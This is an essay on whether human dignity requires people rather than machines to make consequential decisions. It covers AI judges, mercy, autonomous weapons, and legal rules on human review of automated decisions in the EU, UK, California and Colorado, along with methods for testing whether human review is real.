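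Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023) replies in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges* that role reversal serves further ends, which AI judges might achieve in other ways. To give our own examples, if the point is to restrain cruelty, a legislature could cap the sentences that a machine may impose. If the point is self-rule, the voters who adopt the machine are all liable to appear before it. A defender of role reversal can answer that voting for a system in advance is different from facing a defendant and deciding to convict. That difference is real, but it has more to do with understanding what one is doing to a particular person than with vulnerability.

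Existing courts are another problem for the argument, because some judges are unable or unlikely to end up in the position of the people they judge. An immigration judge who is a citizen can't be deported. An adult judge will never again be a child before a juvenile court, and a wealthy one is unlikely to need help with housing. Few people think that these judges lack authority for that reason. A defender could say it is enough that the judge *might have been* in the other person's position, but then the argument depends on the judge's ability to imagine being in that position and no longer on the judge's actual vulnerability. Role reversal is most convincing for criminal juries, where Brennan-Marquez and Henderson first applied it.

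### Whether a machine can show mercy

People use "mercy" for two things. One, which philosophers call equity, is relaxing a rule that is too harsh for a particular case because the person deserves less punishment. President Obama shortened the sentences of many non-violent drug offenders for this reason. A machine that was good at judging whether punishments fit crimes could in principle do this, although the models that Katz and Zamir tested were too rigid. The other, mercy in the strict sense, is sparing someone a punishment that they do deserve.

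The law review article *Mercy in Context* draws on the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, who compares the merciful judge to the reader of a novel. Such a judge sees the crime as part of a life that includes the hardships that came before it. Language models can also read a life story and can probably identify the parts that would move a human reader.

Henderson and Brennan-Marquez nevertheless argue that nobody could automate mercy, even in principle. UConn School of Law's *Mercy, Justice and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a summary of a lecture by Brennan-Marquez, makes the weaker claim that mercy will be "far harder to automate" than justice, because it is by definition undeserved and legal rules can't fully explain it. This claim is easier to defend, but language models don't work by applying explicit rules, so the limits of legal rules are a weaker reason than they used to be for thinking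 mercy is hard to automate.

Suppose a government programs a machine to halve one prison sentence in twenty at random. The prisoners who benefit don't deserve it, and no legal rule explains why they were chosen, yet we wouldn't call it mercy. The process seems to lack someone who is entitled to punish, sees a reason to hold back, and does so. Whether a machine could ever fill that role depends on what it can understand, which is disputed. But when a government frees every prisoner over the age of 80, people do call this merciful, even though nobody has considered the prisoners one by one. So some mercy can come from a general rule, and a machine could apply that rule.

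We have seen Huq's objection that nobody has a right to mercy, and the reply that people can still have a right to ask for it. Huq adds that mercy has become rare even in criminal justice, and that algorithms are an odd place to start reviving it. Defenders of the dignity claim can answer that a system in which officials seldom spare anyone differs from one in which nobody can, because in the second a prisoner has no one to ask for mercy. But Huq notes that an official can sometimes grant mercy after an algorithm has classified a person, so preserving that power doesn't require a human to make the first decision in every case.

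A judge who can spare people can also favour some of them. American federal judges had to follow sentencing guidelines, which Huq describes as a very elementary algorithm, until the Supreme Court made them advisory in 2005. Differences between judges' sentences then increased sharply, almost doubling in some places, and some studies found that racial disparities grew too. We can't tell how much of this came from mercy, but a defendant who got a longer sentence than someone similar would find little dignity in the judge's freedom to choose.

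### Killing by machine

Autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention, are the hardest test of these claims because the stakes are highest on both sides. In *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009), the roboticist Ronald Arkin argued that such machines might eventually obey the laws of war better than soldiers do, because they don't have to shoot first to protect themselves and don't act out of panic or revenge. The substitution test only requires us to suppose that this prediction comes true, for example that soldiers would unlawfully kill ten civilians in 100 attacks and machines would kill four.

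Christof Heyns, then the UN's independent expert on unlawful killings, argued in a 2013 report to the Human Rights Council that this might not be enough, and that a human should make the decision to use lethal force and understand what is lost with each life. In later work, he argued that a machine reduces its targets to data and leaves them no one whose humanity they can appeal to. His case combines several claims. The point about data is an objection to relying on statistics, the point about an appeal concerns mercy, and the demand that someone grasp the loss concerns understanding.

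The philosopher Peter Asaro reached a similar conclusion from law in *On Banning Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2012). A court may not punish someone without considering the case, even if the person is guilty. Asaro argued that killing is likewise arbitrary unless a human has considered whether it is justified in the circumstances. On this view, even when a machine correctly selects a lawful target, the killing wrongs the victim because the machine has not considered whether it is justified. This argument does not depend on a responsibility gap, since it would apply even if a general accepted full blame.

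Dieter Birnbacher, also a philosopher, objected in a 2016 essay that it is hard to see how the victim's dignity depends on whether a person or a machine selected the target. A missile from a piloted aircraft kills just as brutally, and the pilot may know nothing about the people below. Amanda Sharkey, a computer scientist, argued in *Autonomous Weapons Systems, Killer Robots and Human Dignity* (2019) that dignity has too many meanings to be the only basis for opposing these weapons, and that other weapons violate it too. She thought campaigners should give at least as much weight to international stability and the danger of unlawful killings as to dignity.

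Artillery is a serious problem for Heyns and Asaro's argument. An officer who shells an enemy position decides that the attack is justified, but doesn't consider each person there. Defenders of the argument can reply that the officer at least decided to attack this target at this time, whereas nobody makes that decision when a weapon circles for two days and attacks anyone who matches a profile. This reply is a strong objection to machines that pick out individual people long after their release, but it hardly applies to ones that shoot down incoming missiles.

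A machine might also lack the kind of restraint George Orwell showed in the Spanish Civil War. He had a clear shot at an enemy soldier who was running half-dressed and holding up his trousers with both hands, but he didn't fire because he saw him as a fellow creature. The laws of war would have allowed the shot, so a machine that followed them perfectly might well have taken it. Arkin's measure, compliance with the law, doesn't count this kind of restraint. But soldiers also kill people whom the law protects, often out of the fear and anger that Arkin hoped to remove. In the example, keeping human soldiers leads to six more civilian deaths in every 100 attacks. Someone who thinks that killing by machine is wrong in itself has to be willing to accept some extra deaths like these, or say how many would override the objection.

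### Which reasons states give

In August 2026, UN secretary general António Guterres and Mirjana Spoljaric, president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), issued a joint warning about autonomous weapons. Guterres called the autonomous targeting of humans a "moral red line", according to The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026). In a working paper, the ICRC (2026) recommended banning autonomous weapons that target people directly. Under its proposal, other autonomous weapons could attack only objects that are military by nature.

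The distinction between machines that attack tanks and machines that attack people is easier to justify by accuracy than by dignity. A tank is easier to recognise than a combatant in a crowd, so a machine that attacks only tanks will probably kill fewer civilians. But a tank has a crew, and if it is wrong for a machine to kill people whom no human has considered, the crew seems to have the same complaint as a soldier on foot.

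The 128 countries that belong to the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met in Geneva in November. They decide by consensus, so opposition from the United States, Russia and others blocked a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty on autonomous weapons, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The countries instead gave a group of experts two years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an international instrument, and put off deciding whether it would be binding. AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) reports that the conference settled on the word "elaborate" because some countries had objected to "negotiate". The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to one.

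States mostly disagreed about law and security. Russia argued that existing humanitarian law already covers these weapons, and the United States preferred voluntary norms. Most of the participating governments replied that the laws of war weren't designed for automated targeting. According to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025), a General Assembly committee adopted a resolution in November 2025, by 156 votes to 5, that cited the risk of an arms race, miscalculation, a lower threshold for conflict, and weapons reaching armed groups. These reasons are instrumental, but making the machines more accurate wouldn't address them. The committee's 2024 resolution also mentioned ethical concerns, but the passage quoted in Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024) doesn't specify them.

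Diplomats choose reasons that other governments can accept, so this doesn't tell us what they privately believe. But it fits Sharkey's advice. Governments that disagree about dignity can still agree that they don't want these weapons to start a war by accident.

### Checking the claims against ordinary decisions

A sound dignity claim should not count against decisions that seem acceptable. Most people don't mind when a school allocates places by lottery, a speed camera triggers a fine, a machine marks a multiple-choice exam, or a computer grants a benefit automatically. But many would object if an official decided whether to take a child from its parents by adding up points on a form, without thinking about the family. The table shows which of these decisions each claim would count against if taken literally.

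| Decision | No treating people as statistics | The judge grasps the stakes | The judge could stand in the dock | Some chance of mercy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School places by lottery | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Fine from a speed camera | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Machine-marked exam | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Automatic grant of a benefit | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Official who mechanically adds up points | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

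The claim about statistics matches the expected answer in every case. A lottery makes no prediction about anyone, a camera measures what the individual driver did, and the exam and the grant depend on the person's own answers or records. The points on the official's form, by contrast, usually reflect how other families turned out. Insurance is a problem for this claim, because people widely accept prices that depend on group statistics. Although the claim explains the other cases, it gives no reason to require a human, because a machine can also use individual evidence.

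Role reversal matches people's judgements worst. It counts against the four decisions that people accept and allows the one that they don't, because the official in that case could be a parent in the same position. Role reversal explains why we might want fellow citizens on a jury, but when a person merely applies a formula, it doesn't help that the formula could also be applied to them.

The claim about understanding gives the right answer about the official, but it also condemns far too many other decisions. High stakes alone don't seem to make understanding necessary. In 1969, during the Vietnam War, the United States began drawing birth dates at random to decide which young men to draft first. People had many objections to the draft, but giving the lottery the ability to understand the stakes would hardly have met those objections. One person Binns and colleagues interviewed suggested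 that complete randomness might be the fair way to decide. A lottery doesn't judge anyone, so perhaps understanding is necessary only when a decision involves judging someone.

Exams are used to judge people, and a bad mark can change a career, but a multiple-choice paper leaves the marker nothing to judge once someone has written the answer key. The student who was disappointed that a computer graded her creative essay had more reason to complain, because that grade required a judgement about her work. Mercy would be inappropriate in either exam, since a generous mark for one candidate is unfair to the others.

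Automatic grants are the best test of this claim. If it were degrading to have a computer process your claim without human attention, it would be degrading whether the answer was yes or no. But hardly anyone who receives a correct payment feels wronged by the lack of human attention. The mercy claim explains this difference between grants and refusals, because someone who gets what they asked for doesn't need mercy. The claim about understanding can also explain it if we limit that claim to decisions that impose burdens, since it is reasonable to think that we owe more to people we harm than to people we help.

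The claim about mercy also needs a limit, as speed cameras show. A driver who was rushing an injured child to hospital should be able to explain this to somebody, but an appeal is enough for that, so a human doesn't need to consider every fine. The claims about understanding and mercy are therefore plausible only for severe burdens, and only where the decision involves a judgement about the person that fixed criteria don't settle.

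### When people would rather face a machine

Huq doubts that officials show people more respect than machines do, citing places like busy welfare offices and criminal courts, where an official may assess someone in a few minutes. The person has to listen while a powerful stranger, who may dislike them, discusses their failings, perhaps in public. Huq thinks an impersonal machine could often protect people's dignity better.

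Defenders of the claim have two good answers. First, hurried or hostile officials are a reason to improve working conditions rather than to replace officials with machines. But this only helps if somebody will pay for the improvement, and people who use these offices now have to choose between the machine and the official they would actually get. Second, avoiding contempt isn't the same as being respected. If a machine can't despise anyone, it probably can't respect anyone either. That seems right, but a claimant can still reasonably prefer no attitude at all to a strong chance of contempt.

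Locci and Massoni (2025), in *Judged by Robots*, tested such preferences in a public good game with punishment. In this laboratory game, each player gains by contributing less to a shared fund, but the group does best if everyone contributes. Players who had broken the rules preferred an algorithm to a human punisher when their violation was serious and they didn't know how severe the penalty would be. This is some evidence against the mercy claim, because these players had the most to gain from mercy. They may have expected a human punisher to be angry rather than merciful.

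People rated human and algorithmic penalties as similarly fair, except that they thought a less severe penalty was fairer when a human judge chose it. So participants seem to have valued leniency from a human, although serious offenders were unwilling to rely on getting it. The human judges were usually reluctant to hand over the decision, but less so when they had no discretion over the penalty. That also makes sense if a human's contribution is the power to choose.

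A penalty in a game is very different from years in prison, so we can't infer from these results what real defendants would want. But the results fit the red-light camera study, in which distrust of the police made people prefer the machine. Anyone who defends human judgement for the sake of the person affected should at least take seriously that this person may not want it.

### Human attention as a privilege

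People with money and influence often get human attention without any legal right to it. In *Analog Privilege* (2024), Lévesque uses the title phrase for the unearned ability to avoid AI systems and deal with people instead. Wealthy litigants hire lawyers, while others use cheap legal software. Social networks have a person review high-profile users' posts in cases where they would automatically remove an ordinary user's post. Lévesque also describes child welfare systems that flag poor families for seeking mental health care through public insurance, while families who pay a private therapist for the same condition never appear in the data.

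The rich may choose human treatment because it gets them better results, so their choice doesn't show that it is better for people's dignity. A family that stays out of a child welfare database avoids an investigation, which is valuable however respectful the investigators are. Lévesque argues that power lies in having the choice, because people with power can use the systems that help them and avoid the ones that control them.

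A right to human review on request can reproduce this inequality. Suppose a program refuses 1,000 people, 200 of them well-off. Half of the well-off people ask for a human review, but only a tenth of the other 800 do. The well-off then get 100 reviews and everyone else gets 80, so a fifth of the people get more than half of the reviews. If the state owes everyone human attention as a matter of dignity, it should provide it without waiting for a request. Abolishing the reviews would also make people equal, but it would deny everyone the attention they are owed under this claim.

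### Where a dignity claim survives, and what it costs

A dignity claim passes these tests when someone deliberately imposes a severe burden on a particular person, and the decision depends on a judgement about that person which fixed criteria don't settle. The person then has a plausible claim to have the decision considered by someone who understands what the burden would mean and has the power to spare them. Criminal convictions and long prison sentences are the clearest examples. Taking a child from its parents and choosing to kill an identified individual in war probably qualify too. Role reversal is a further reason to have jurors in criminal trials.

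The claim is much weaker for loans, fines, exam marks and benefits with fixed conditions, although people may still need a human decision-maker for other reasons. Bail is a borderline case because jail before trial is a severe burden, but the decision rests largely on a prediction. Much of the objection to it is about the use of statistics, which a human judge may also rely on.

Even in the clearest cases, the claim depends on the premise that machines lack the relevant kind of understanding, which nobody can currently prove. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson concede, in a joke about robot defendants, that a very different kind of machine might qualify. The claim also rules out a human who signs without thinking, so honouring it takes time. Suppose a country's courts pass 5,000 long prison sentences a year, and a judge needs six hours to consider each one properly. The judges would need 30,000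 hours a year, which is the full working time of about 20 judges.

The extra errors may matter more than the salaries. If judges would wrongly convict 150 of those people and a machine only 100, requiring human judges sends 50 more innocent people to prison each year. A government could avoid some of this harm by letting the judge acquit someone or shorten a sentence, but not convict against the machine's recommendation or impose a harsher sentence than it recommends. Juries in England and the United States already have a similar one-way power, since prosecutors usually can't appeal an acquittal. Under this rule, the judge could spare people without adding wrongful convictions, but might also release a greater number of dangerous offenders and spare some kinds of defendant more readily than others.

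## Matching the human's role to the reason, and checking that it is real

Suppose a warehouse company uses software to measure how fast its staff work and recommend whom to dismiss. The company could have an analyst check whether a faulty scanner made someone look slow. It could have a manager ask each worker for an explanation before dismissing them. Or it could name a director who explains dismissals to people who complain and reverses the mistaken ones. Any of these might satisfy a law that merely requires "human involvement", but they do different things for the worker.

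| Reason | Human role that fits it | When the human has to act | When the role fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Someone who reviews the kinds of case where overrides help, or who tests and repairs the whole system; sometimes nobody | Before an error takes effect | Overrides do at least as much harm as good |
| A hearing | Someone who listens to the person affected and can change the decision | Before the decision is final | The listener has no power or has already decided |
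| Answerability | A named person who knows why the decision went as it did and has authority to correct it | Whenever the person affected asks | The named person can only repeat the machine's output |
| Dignity | Someone who makes the judgement themselves, at least for severe punishments | At the moment of decision | The person adopts the machine's conclusion without thinking |

If the reason for human review is accuracy, the best number of case reviewers may be zero. When both kinds of mistake are equally bad, a reviewer improves accuracy only if more than half of their overrides are right. An agency whose reviewers don't meet that threshold would do better to spend the money on testing the system.

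A human role that suits one reason can be useless for another. An agency that cares only about accuracy will send its officials the cases they are good at. If those make up 5% of the total, the people in the other 95% get no human attention. But if the state owes people a hearing, it owes one to people with clear-cut cases too.

People also put humans into automated systems for reasons not listed in the table. According to Crick's *Human rights in the loop* (2026), Rebecca Crootof and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that a human may be there to slow a process down or to act as the interface between the machine and the public. Someone whose job is to slow down drone strikes needs the power to delay them, but doesn't need to be good at spotting targets.

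### Moving people out of the loop

Adams-Prassl thinks the European right to a human decision has failed on every count, and he wants lawmakers to protect human agency instead of human decisions. In an interview for University of Oxford's *The algorithmic boss*, he said that a human in the loop may be a good start but "often it won't work", because it doesn't necessarily prevent bias or error. He also proposes involving people before, after and above the loop.

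In the warehouse, staff representatives before the loop could negotiate whether a toilet break counts as idle time. People after the loop could hear challenges to particular dismissals. Someone above the loop could audit the software and switch it off. According to the interview, the EU's Platform Work Directive, which gives new rights to 43 million gig workers, adopted several parts of a blueprint by Adams-Prassl's research team.

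This proposal works well when the reason for requiring a human is accuracy or answerability. One negotiation about toilet breaks could prevent more wrongful dismissals than a manager could by reviewing them one by one. The proposal works less well when the reason is to give the worker a hearing, since someone who steps in after the decision may meet the worker only after their wages have stopped. The company could solve this by delaying each dismissal until any challenge is over. People outside the loop can't satisfy the claim that a human must make the judgement, but that claim is much weaker for a dismissal than for a long prison sentence.

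The policy researcher Ben Green criticised oversight rules more directly. In 2022, he reviewed 41 policies that prescribe human oversight of government algorithms. Some restrict decisions that machines make alone, others stress officials' discretion, and others demand meaningful human input. As Crick summarises the review, Green argued that the policies often give people tasks that the evidence suggests they can't reliably perform. He also argued that they can reassure the public about flawed systems. Green proposed that an agency should have to show evidence that its form of oversight works, and get public approval, before it adopts an algorithm.

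Green's evidence is mostly about whether people notice and correct a machine's errors. It is a strong objection to a reviewer whose purpose is accuracy, but not to an official whose purpose is to listen, because a hearing may be worth having even if it corrects few errors. His point about false reassurance still applies to every role in the table, since a powerless listener can mislead people as badly as a careless reviewer.

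### Real and apparent involvement

*Strange Loops* (Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser, 2019) distinguishes whether a human is in the loop from whether one *appears* to be, which gives four possible combinations.

| | A human is in the loop | No human is in the loop |
|---|---|---|
| **A human appears to be in the loop** | *Manifest humanity*: a doctor makes a diagnosis with the help of imaging software | *Skeuomorphic humanity*: a clerk announces a decision but can't change it |
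| **No human appears to be in the loop** | *Faux automation*: a delivery robot seems to steer itself, but a distant worker directs it | *Full automation*: a lottery allocates something and everyone knows it |

"Skeuomorphic" is a designer's word for a feature that imitates an older product, such as the shutter click of a phone camera that has no shutter. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues apply the word to a clerk at a vehicle registration office who turns a driver away because the insurance card is on a phone instead of paper. The driver may think a good argument could persuade the clerk, but the clerk has no authority to make exceptions. Cigna's insurance denials belong in the same category if its former employees described them correctly.

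This kind of mistake leads the person affected to waste effort on someone who can't help, and they may never look for someone who can. The public also loses the chance to debate whether a machine should make such decisions, because people think officials still make them. The temptation to pretend that a human decides is strong, since survey respondents rate a decision as fair even when a human barely reviews it.

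Appearances can still have some value of their own. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues note that American judges must step aside from a case even if they only look biased. But a judge who looks impartial must also *be* impartial, so this rule doesn't justify pretending that a person made a decision.

Faux automation fails when the human is there to hear people or answer to them, even though it seems less harmful because the person affected gets more human attention than they expected. Suppose a bank advertises instant automated loan decisions, but an employee reads each file. If the employee is good at it, the decisions are accurate. The employee can stay out of sight if that is the only reason for having a human. But applicants don't know there is anyone to persuade, and they can't ask the employee to explain a refusal.

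Brennan-Marquez and colleagues acknowledge that the grid is a simplification. People can have more or less influence on a decision, and applicants may know that a human is involved but misjudge what the human does.

### The European right and its way out

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to face a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if a contract makes the decision necessary, a statute authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented to it. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must let the person obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision.

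The rights to intervene, speak and contest serve accuracy, a hearing and answerability reasonably well, although the person affected may be able to use them only after the decision has taken effect. It is harder to find a reason that fits the ban itself. If the ban is meant to protect dignity, it is too broad, because it treats an ordinary loan refusal like far graver decisions. If it is meant to improve accuracy, it can block a machine that makes fewer mistakes than people do, yet it doesn't apply when a person accepts a bad machine's recommendation.

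The GDPR's ban applies only to decisions that are "solely" automated. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a British guide, notes that the regulation's preamble explains this as "without any human intervention", though the preamble is only indicative. On a literal reading, one person's signature would be enough to escape the ban. SmarterArticles' *No Robo Bosses Act* (2026) cites researcher Ben Wagner's 2019 warning about "quasi-automation", in which a person rubber-stamps each decision and rules written for purely automated decisions no longer apply.

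European regulators and courts have tried to close this gap. Official guidelines from 2018, which Brennan-Marquez and colleagues quote, say that human oversight must be more than a "token gesture" and come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision.

The Court of Justice of the EU went further in December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA calculated credit scores and banks decided whether to lend, so SCHUFA could say that it had made no decision, and a bank could say that its decision was not solely automated. The court held that producing the score is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was low.

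This is a sensible way to find out who really decides, but you can't tell from the agreement rate why banks follow a score. They might follow it in almost all cases because nobody there thinks about it, or because they have checked it carefully and found it excellent.

Two Amsterdam courts disagreed about whether humans had a real role in Uber's decisions to deactivate drivers' accounts for suspected fraud. Uber said that its employees had reviewed the cases, and in 2021 the district court accepted this as real human involvement. The court of appeal reversed that ruling in April 2023, holding that Uber had not shown that the employees' part was much more than symbolic. In a parallel case against the ride company Ola, the district court held that automatic deductions from drivers' pay were also automated decisions. The Uber rulings show how much depends on who has to prove whether the human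 review was real. A driver can't see what happens in a review office, so it makes sense to expect the company to produce the evidence.

The Dutch data protection authority, in cooperation with its French counterpart, has since fined Uber €824,990,000 over automated decisions about drivers, according to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026). PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) reports the authority's finding that between 2018 and 2022 Uber's software deactivated accounts for suspected fraud or low ratings without any human involvement. The authority also found that Uber had failed to tell drivers about these automated decisions. Hennis's *Meaningful Human Involvement Is Not A Rubber Stamp* (2026) reports that Uber is appealing and says people are now involved.

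Adding even a conscientious human reviewer can remove a person's rights under Article 22. Suppose a company tries to make its decisions more accurate by adding an expert who reads each driver's file carefully but never speaks to the driver. The decision is then no longer solely automated, so the driver loses the Article 22 right to express a view and contest the decision.

### Britain's change of approach

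Britain inherited Article 22 from the EU but replaced it in February 2026. Under the new rules, a decision is solely automated if it has "no meaningful human involvement", which rules out a literal reading of "solely". But organisations may now make such decisions in most circumstances, provided they tell people about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest it. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. Adams-Prassl said the change meant Britain would no longer have "a general right to a human decision".

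This moves the human from making decisions to handling complaints about them. The change is reasonable if the purpose is to correct errors or to make someone answerable to the people affected, provided that those people use the safeguards. It is a loss for anyone who thinks people are entitled to a hearing before a decision is made, because the safeguards apply after the organisation has decided.

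*Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), from the British Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, calls for a dedicated AI bill and a new regulator. It also argues that responsibility for preventing harm should rest with those best able to prevent it, and that technology companies have too much freedom to pass liability to the organisations that use their systems. This fits answerability well, because an official who bought a system may be unable to explain it.

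The committee also rejects the view that the "mere presence" of a human in the loop is enough. As Crick describes its position, a reviewer should know enough, and be independent enough, to form a view that is not simply shaped by the system's output. Crick adds that the reviewer must be allowed to act on that view and be able to do so in the time available. The committee's recommendations are not law, and they leave a problem for agencies that want accuracy, because a reviewer who is never influenced by a good system will sometimes be wrong when the system was right.

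### Overseers under the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act applies to "high-risk" systems, which include many tools for hiring, credit, public benefits and courts. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. An overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. *AI's human in the loop means you*, an opinion column by McClune (2026), says that most global companies will have to comply by December 2027. The original deadline was August 2026.

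Article 14's stated aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. That is an instrumental reason, and most of the overseer's powers fit it. The article's weakness, which Green identified, is that telling people about automation bias doesn't show that they can resist it, and Article 14 doesn't require anyone to prove that the overseer's changes improve decisions.

Under a separate article, the organisation that uses the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. *Judges-in-the-loop* (2026) considers what happens if courts make the judges who use the system its overseers. A judge has ample authority over a case but may have little training in how software fails. The judge would also have to decide about this defendant and notice if the tool is going wrong for defendants in general, and these two jobs can compete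 for attention. A court could give the second job to a specialist who sees results from many cases.

Article 14 provides for an overseer, which serves accuracy. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of some high-risk decisions, including the system's role in them, which serves answerability. Neither article gives the person affected a hearing, where they could talk to someone about the decision.

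### California's corroborating reviewer

In September 2026, California's governor signed SB 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act", which takes effect in July 2027. As SmarterArticles describes the law, employers may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. If they rely primarily on one, a human reviewer must corroborate its output with other information, such as personnel records, the person's work or witness interviews. If the reviewer can't corroborate the output, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it.

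This is a better design for accuracy than a bare right to override, because a reviewer under SB 947 has to find information beyond the system's output. Years ago, Amazon's Baltimore warehouse, which had roughly 2,500 full-time workers, dismissed about 300 for inefficiency in just over a year. Amazon said that supervisors could override the system, but that doesn't show whether they investigated anything. Review under SB 947 can also save people the system selected for dismissal but can't add anyone to the list, which makes sense if wrongly dismissing someone is worse than keeping a slow worker.

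Corroboration can fail in two ways. People who look for support for a conclusion tend to find it, so an employer should also ask reviewers to look for evidence against the output. The supporting records may also come from the same source as the output. If a manager calls an employee slow in an evaluation after reading the machine's productivity figures, the evaluation adds no independent evidence.

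The law's supporters gave a broader reason for it. Lorena Gonzalez, president of the labour federation that sponsored it, said that "bosses should have souls". She seems to be appealing to dignity or a hearing, but the law lets a reviewer corroborate a dismissal from records without hearing the worker's side. The employer must tell the worker about the machine's part, but only after the dismissal. An earlier bill, which the governor vetoed in 2025, would have required advance notice. Workers also can't sue under SB 947, so their chance of an answer depends partly on whether public officials take up their case.

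### Colorado's presumption of influence

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers tools that "materially influence" important decisions about work, housing, credit, insurance, health care, education and public services. A tool does so if its output is more than a trivial factor in the decision and affects the outcome. The bill's duties begin on 1 January 2027.

Nobody can see directly whether a score changed someone's mind, so the state's attorney general adopted a presumption in November. The rules, quoted in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026), presume that a tool's output influenced a decision if the tool ranks, scores, classifies or recommends a person and the organisation reviews that output before or during the decision. The employer can rebut this with evidence that the decision-maker independently analysed substantial other information and had the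 time, expertise and authority to do so.

The rules give the example of a hiring manager who looks at work samples, interviews each candidate and sees their AI scores. The presumption applies because the manager saw the scores, but the employer can probably rebut it with evidence of the review. The employer can't rebut it if the manager simply hires the top-ranked candidate.

This puts the burden of proof on the side that has the records, much as the Amsterdam appeal court did. How hard the presumption should be to rebut is a choice, and in August officials published two alternative standards that differed mainly on this point, according to Byte Back (2026). The adopted version tests whether the manager was independent, whereas Green would test whether the manager's involvement works. An employer could prove that its managers carefully analyse every candidate and still have no evidence that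 they choose well.

An employer that rebuts the presumption may also take its tool outside the law, leaving a rejected candidate with no notice of the tool's role and no right to a review. California's new privacy rules have a similar exemption. According to Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, they apply only if a tool makes a significant decision without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and have authority to change the decision. Under both sets of rules, real human judgement can replace the rights a candidate would otherwise have. That is reasonable if the judgement improves accuracy, but a rejected candidate who wants an explanation may be worse off.

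When Colorado's law does apply, people can ask for "meaningful human review" of a decision that went against them. The reviewer must consider the available primary evidence, understand the main factors behind the output and have the authority to change the decision. They must not default to the machine's answer. This is one of the clearest legal definitions of a real review, and it suits answerability because a reviewer who meets it should be able to explain the result. According to Staney, the rules give organisations 45 days to finish a review and don't let AI assist in it. A reviewer who works without AI is more likely to form an independent view, though possibly a less accurate one.

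The definition suits a hearing less well, because it doesn't require the reviewer to listen to the person and the review comes after the decision. Organisations also have to provide the review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". Weighing the cost makes sense if the review is meant to reduce errors, since cheaper methods might reduce them further. But if people are entitled to a hearing as a matter of respect, cost is a weak excuse for refusing one.

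The law also exempts tools that only summarise or organise information for a human, even though a summary can omit the most important fact.

Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), an August draft, addressed the gap between real and apparent involvement by requiring notices to describe the part that any human reviewer played. One example is a notice informing a rejected job applicant that the employer gave an automated score the same weight as the interviewers' scores. The adopted rules are not yet final, according to Staney, and a court has suspended enforcement while it considers a challenge by the AI company xAI.

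### How to tell whether a review is real

Many people look first at how often reviewers disagree with the machine, though a low override rate can mean either that reviewers defer too readily or that the machine is usually right. Hennis suggests that a reviewer should reach a different outcome "often enough to prove the route is real", and under Colorado's rules an employer can cite a past decision that went against the machine's output.

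Suppose one machine is 97% accurate and its reviewer corrects every error. In 1,000 decisions, the reviewer makes 30 overrides and leaves no errors. Another machine is 85% accurate, and its reviewer corrects only one error in five. That reviewer also makes 30 overrides but leaves 120 errors, so both have an override rate of 3%. If the agency required a rate of 10%, the first reviewer would have to overturn 70 correct decisions, while the second could meet the target with 70 more overrides, right or wrong. Agencies need checks besides the override rate, and each of those can mislead too.

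A very short time per case can prove that a review was nominal. If a file takes four minutes to read, nobody judged it in ten seconds, and the 1.2 seconds that Cigna's doctors reportedly averaged would rule out almost any review of a patient's records. But a long time is weak evidence of a real review, because the reviewer may have left the file open while doing something else. Averages also hide how reviewers divide their time between cases. A reviewer who spends ten seconds on each of 90 cases and half an hour on each of another ten averages just over three minutes, about the same as someone who spends three minutes on every case. The first reviewer may be sensibly concentrating on the hard cases, which helps accuracy but leaves 90 people without a hearing.

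**Planted errors.** The agency can mix wrong recommendations into the reviewer's work and count how many the reviewer catches. Of 100 planted errors, the better reviewer in the example should catch nearly all and the worse one about 20. The agency also has to include correct recommendations, because a reviewer who rejects everything will catch every error. It should use copies of old cases, so a missed error doesn't harm anyone.

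The test will overstate how well reviewers catch mistakes if the planted errors are easier to spot than real ones. A wrong date of birth, for example, is easier to see than a misunderstanding of someone's medical history. Agencies can copy real mistakes found on appeal, but this leaves out the mistakes nobody noticed. Reviewers may also become more alert if planted errors are much more common than real ones. Even a perfect score shows only that the reviewer can detect errors, not that they listen to people.

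**Information the machine lacked.** A reviewer who has only the machine's score can do little more than guess when it is wrong. The agency can record what else reviewers consulted and whether it changed their view. This check is the closest to what SB 947 requires. But reviewers may open a document without reading it, and a second document may repeat the machine's own figures. Extra information can also make decisions worse, as when experts compared with a formula did worse if they had interviewed the person. So the agency should compare results with and without the extra information. The check matters less for a hearing, where the official might have the same facts as the machine but still owe the person a chance to argue about them.

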